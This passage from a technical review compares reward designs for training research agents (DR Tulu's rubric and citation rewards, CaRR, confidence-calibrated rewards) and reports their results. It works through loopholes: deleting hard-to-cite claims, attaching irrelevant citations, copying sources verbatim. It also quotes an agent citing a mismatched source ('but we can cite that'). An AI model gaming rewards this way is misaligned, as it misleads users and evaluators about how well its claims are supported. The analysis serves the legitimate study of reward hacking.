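CaRR needs a question with a known answer and explicit conditions. A request for a research report has neither, so Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*, score reports against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that question. A judging model gives each criterion a mark $m_k$ of 0, 0.5 or 1, and with weights $w_k$ the score is

$$S = \frac{\sum_k w_k m_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

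Criteria that describe faults have negative weights. If all weights have size 1, a report that fully meets one criterion, half meets another and shows one fault scores (1 + 0.5 − 1)/2, or 0.25.

A language model writes the first criteria after a web search on the question. At each training step, it compares the agent's latest reports and the evidence the agent found, then adds criteria that separate the good reports from the bad. The system discards any added criterion on which all the reports score the same, since it can't affect the advantages. Of the remaining added criteria, it keeps up to five that separate the reports most. The agent also receives smaller rewards for format, citations and the number of searches, with no extra credit after the third search.

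Shao and colleagues started from Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned it on about 16,000 trajectories, mostly from GPT-5, and then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Measure | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Science reports, criteria met | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Science reports, citation precision | 65.3 | 90.5 |
| Science reports, citation recall | 51.6 | 71.6 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 38.1 | 52.8 |
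| DeepResearchBench (general reports) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| WebWalkerQA (short answers, several steps) | 31.9 | 39.0 |

The last row is a good sign for reasoning depth, because the reinforcement learning included no short-answer questions.

The experiments do not include an answer-only run from the same starting point, and such a run would be hard to set up for questions without a single answer. The closest comparison is between kinds of fixed rubric, each used for 500 steps from an earlier checkpoint with an average score of 54.7. The score rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, 55.6 with criteria written from the language model's memory, and 56.7 with criteria written after a search. In a longer run, letting the criteria change added as much as two more points. Searching helps to make the criteria specific. About 56% of those written after a search stated a particular fact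 that the report should contain, compared with 22% of those written from memory.

Shao and colleagues switched off the citation reward after 650 steps because it slowed training. In a comparison up to step 1,300, average scores were slightly better without it (61.2 against 60.6). But citation quality later dropped, and they switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. The earlier comparison was evidently too short to show the drop.

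The CaRR agents searched more and more during training, whereas DR Tulu's tool calls and output length fell early, rose slowly, then declined again after thousands of steps. Shao and colleagues suggest that the limits on length and tool calls caused the late decline. The finished agent makes about four calls per science question, just above the number at which the search reward stops growing.

Neither reward scores the thinking trace, so neither directly penalises an agent for following a false lead there.

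### When a citation earns more than it should

DR Tulu's citation reward starts by extracting the claims from a report. If a claim has citations, a judge rates how far the cited snippets support it (0, 0.5 or 1) and whether they are relevant (0 or 1), and the claim's score is the harmonic mean of the two. A claim without a citation scores 1 if the judge thinks it needs none and 0 otherwise. With $\bar F$ for the average claim score and $V$ for the share of cited labels that point to a snippet the agent really retrieved,

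$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\bar F + 0.4\,V$$

Suppose a short answer makes one well-cited claim, that King John granted Magna Carta, and may add that his father was Henry II.

| What happens to the second claim | Citation reward |
|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 1.0 |
| Cited to a relevant snippet that only partly supports it | 0.9 |
| Cited to an irrelevant snippet | 0.7 |
| Not cited, and the judge wants a citation | 0.7 |
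| Not cited, and the judge wants none | 1.0 |
| Deleted | 1.0 |

The last row shows the incentive to trim, which arises because deleting a claim that is hard to cite earns as much reward as finding a source for it. Only the rubric score, which rewards coverage, counteracts this. CaRR doesn't have this loophole because its denominator is the number of statements in the question, so an agent that skips one loses credit.

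The reports do not seem to have become less thorough overall, since DR Tulu met more criteria after training as well as citing better. But a model could still replace a disputed finding that is hard to document with two that are easy to document. Detecting this would require listing the relevant facts in advance, including the disputed and hard-to-document ones, and counting how many still appear in the reports after training, which neither team did.

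The $V$ term has a different weakness in that it can reward irrelevant citations. If neither claim has a citation and the judge decides that both need one, the reward is 0, but attaching irrelevant snippets to both raises it to 0.4. A model can also copy the retrieved text word for word, which makes every citation accurate but the report useless. Shao and colleagues give copying as an example of what a negative criterion can catch, but the behaviour they measured was answering in Python code.

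A citation can also support its sentence without supporting the answer. One BrowseComp question asked for the nationality of a journalist who had researched a novel with help from a particular spy. The answer-only agent failed to identify the spy, settled on the American writer David Ignatius and cited an encyclopaedia entry calling him American. The citation was accurate, but nothing connected Ignatius to the spy. CaRR's third test is designed to catch such gaps.

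The citation-aware agent found the right journalist, an Australian, and Zhang and colleagues present the case as fully solved. But one condition was that the spy's husband had blown his cover to a group of foreign officers. In its trace, the agent notes that its source describes a former acquaintance instead, then adds "but we can cite that". A strict judge should reject that statement, though the right answer would still score at least 0.7.

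It is uncertain how often judges miss such mismatches. Zhang and colleagues checked their judge by hand and found it was right on 95.1% of 164 statements, but these came from only ten trajectories of an agent that had not yet trained against it. Support checks on other text can be much less accurate, and the small checker trained by Yuan and colleagues reached a macro F1 of only 69.0 on ClearFacts. Some tests are also lenient by design. In a trial of DR Tulu on questions about disease-causing gene variants, the judge was instructed to accept a source if only its title was available and the title looked relevant.

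### More confident after searching

Search results can make a model more confident in an answer even when it is wrong. In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to state its confidence in three conditions: answering directly, using a tool when prompted to, and using a tool after reinforcement learning. To compare the same questions across conditions, they averaged its confidence over those it got wrong in all three. Each table cell gives overall accuracy, then this average confidence.

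| Tool and test | Direct | Prompted to use the tool | Trained to use the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, Natural Questions | 15.5% / 0.88 | 34.3% / 0.90 | 43.1% / 0.95 |
| Search, HotpotQA | 18.7% / 0.86 | 22.4% / 0.91 | 27.4% / 0.97 |
| Code, MATH-500 | 63.4% / 0.97 | 48.6% / 0.91 | 77.0% / 0.89 |
| Code, AIME 2025 | 15.7% / 0.97 | 5.8% / 0.90 | 19.8% / 0.88 |

Searching made the model more accurate but also increased its confidence in the answers it still got wrong, whereas running code reduced that confidence. Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, because search returns plausible but inconclusive text, while a program either runs or fails. That seems reasonable, but they did not vary the amount of noise. They also tested search only on factual questions and code only on mathematics, so the subject could account for part of the difference. The experiment used only one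 small model.

The finding still matters for rewards that check support, because a passage that mentions a wrong candidate answer can make a guess look supported to both the agent and a lenient judge. Neither CaRR nor DR Tulu includes a reward term for stated confidence, so neither directly discourages the agent from presenting a poorly supported answer as certain.

Xuan and colleagues added such a term while training three models, each with three to seven billion parameters, to search a copy of Wikipedia. Their reward resembles RLCR but guarantees that any right answer scores above any wrong one. Compared with the baselines, calibration error fell by up to 68%, AUROC rose by up to 17%, and accuracy stayed competitive. Because the reward doesn't check the evidence, the agent learns how often its answers are right but not which sources to trust.

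*FALCA* (2026) addresses agents that accept a weak candidate early and keep it for the rest of the search. It describes building training trajectories with a second component, the Falsifier, that challenges each candidate before it enters the agent's notes. The system removes rejected candidates and turns unresolved conditions into new search targets. The agent learns from these trajectories through fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning.

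### Conclusions that no source states

A research report should do more than repeat its sources, so these rewards also have to account for inferred claims, such as the earlier example that King John granted Magna Carta sixteen years after he came to the throne. An agent might write this after retrieving one snippet for each date.

Under DR Tulu's citation reward, the score for that sentence depends partly on whether the agent cites the snippets. If it cites both, the judge sees them together and can give full credit, but a judge that requires a direct statement may give half credit or none. Without a citation, the sentence scores 0 if the judge requires one and 1 if the judge treats the sentence as the writer's own reasoning. In the last case, "fifteen years" would also score 1, because the citation reward doesn't check uncited reasoning. A rubric criterion might catch the mistake, but only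 if it covers that point.

CaRR checks inference more strictly but checks less of it. It compares the final conclusion with a known answer and the steps with cited pages, so a false conclusion receives no reward. Any inference in the explanation that goes beyond the conditions in the question does not affect the reward.

In DR Tulu's sample report on a gene variant, the citations cover the premises, such as the variant's listing in a clinical database and the inheritance pattern of the related diseases, but not the conclusion that the variant probably causes disease by making a calcium channel overactive. The report states that it found no direct laboratory test of the variant, as a careful writer would, but the citation reward has no term that credits this disclosure.

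On the gene questions, DR Tulu was competitive with much larger systems in how well its sources supported the cited claims, but systems built on GPT-5 and Gemini gave correct final answers more often, so good citations evidently don't guarantee good conclusions. The trial's measure of synthesis recorded only whether a report contained at least one statement relating its sources to each other, so a report could pass with a mistaken comparison.

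There is little sign that these rewards led the agents to quote sources without analysing them. On DeepResearchBench, DR Tulu's score for depth rose from 35.3 to 44.5 during reinforcement learning, and the larger CaRR agent scored 35.9 for insight, compared with 31.7 after answer-only training. A judging model based these scores on how analytical the reports were, and a report can score well with an inference that its sources do not justify.
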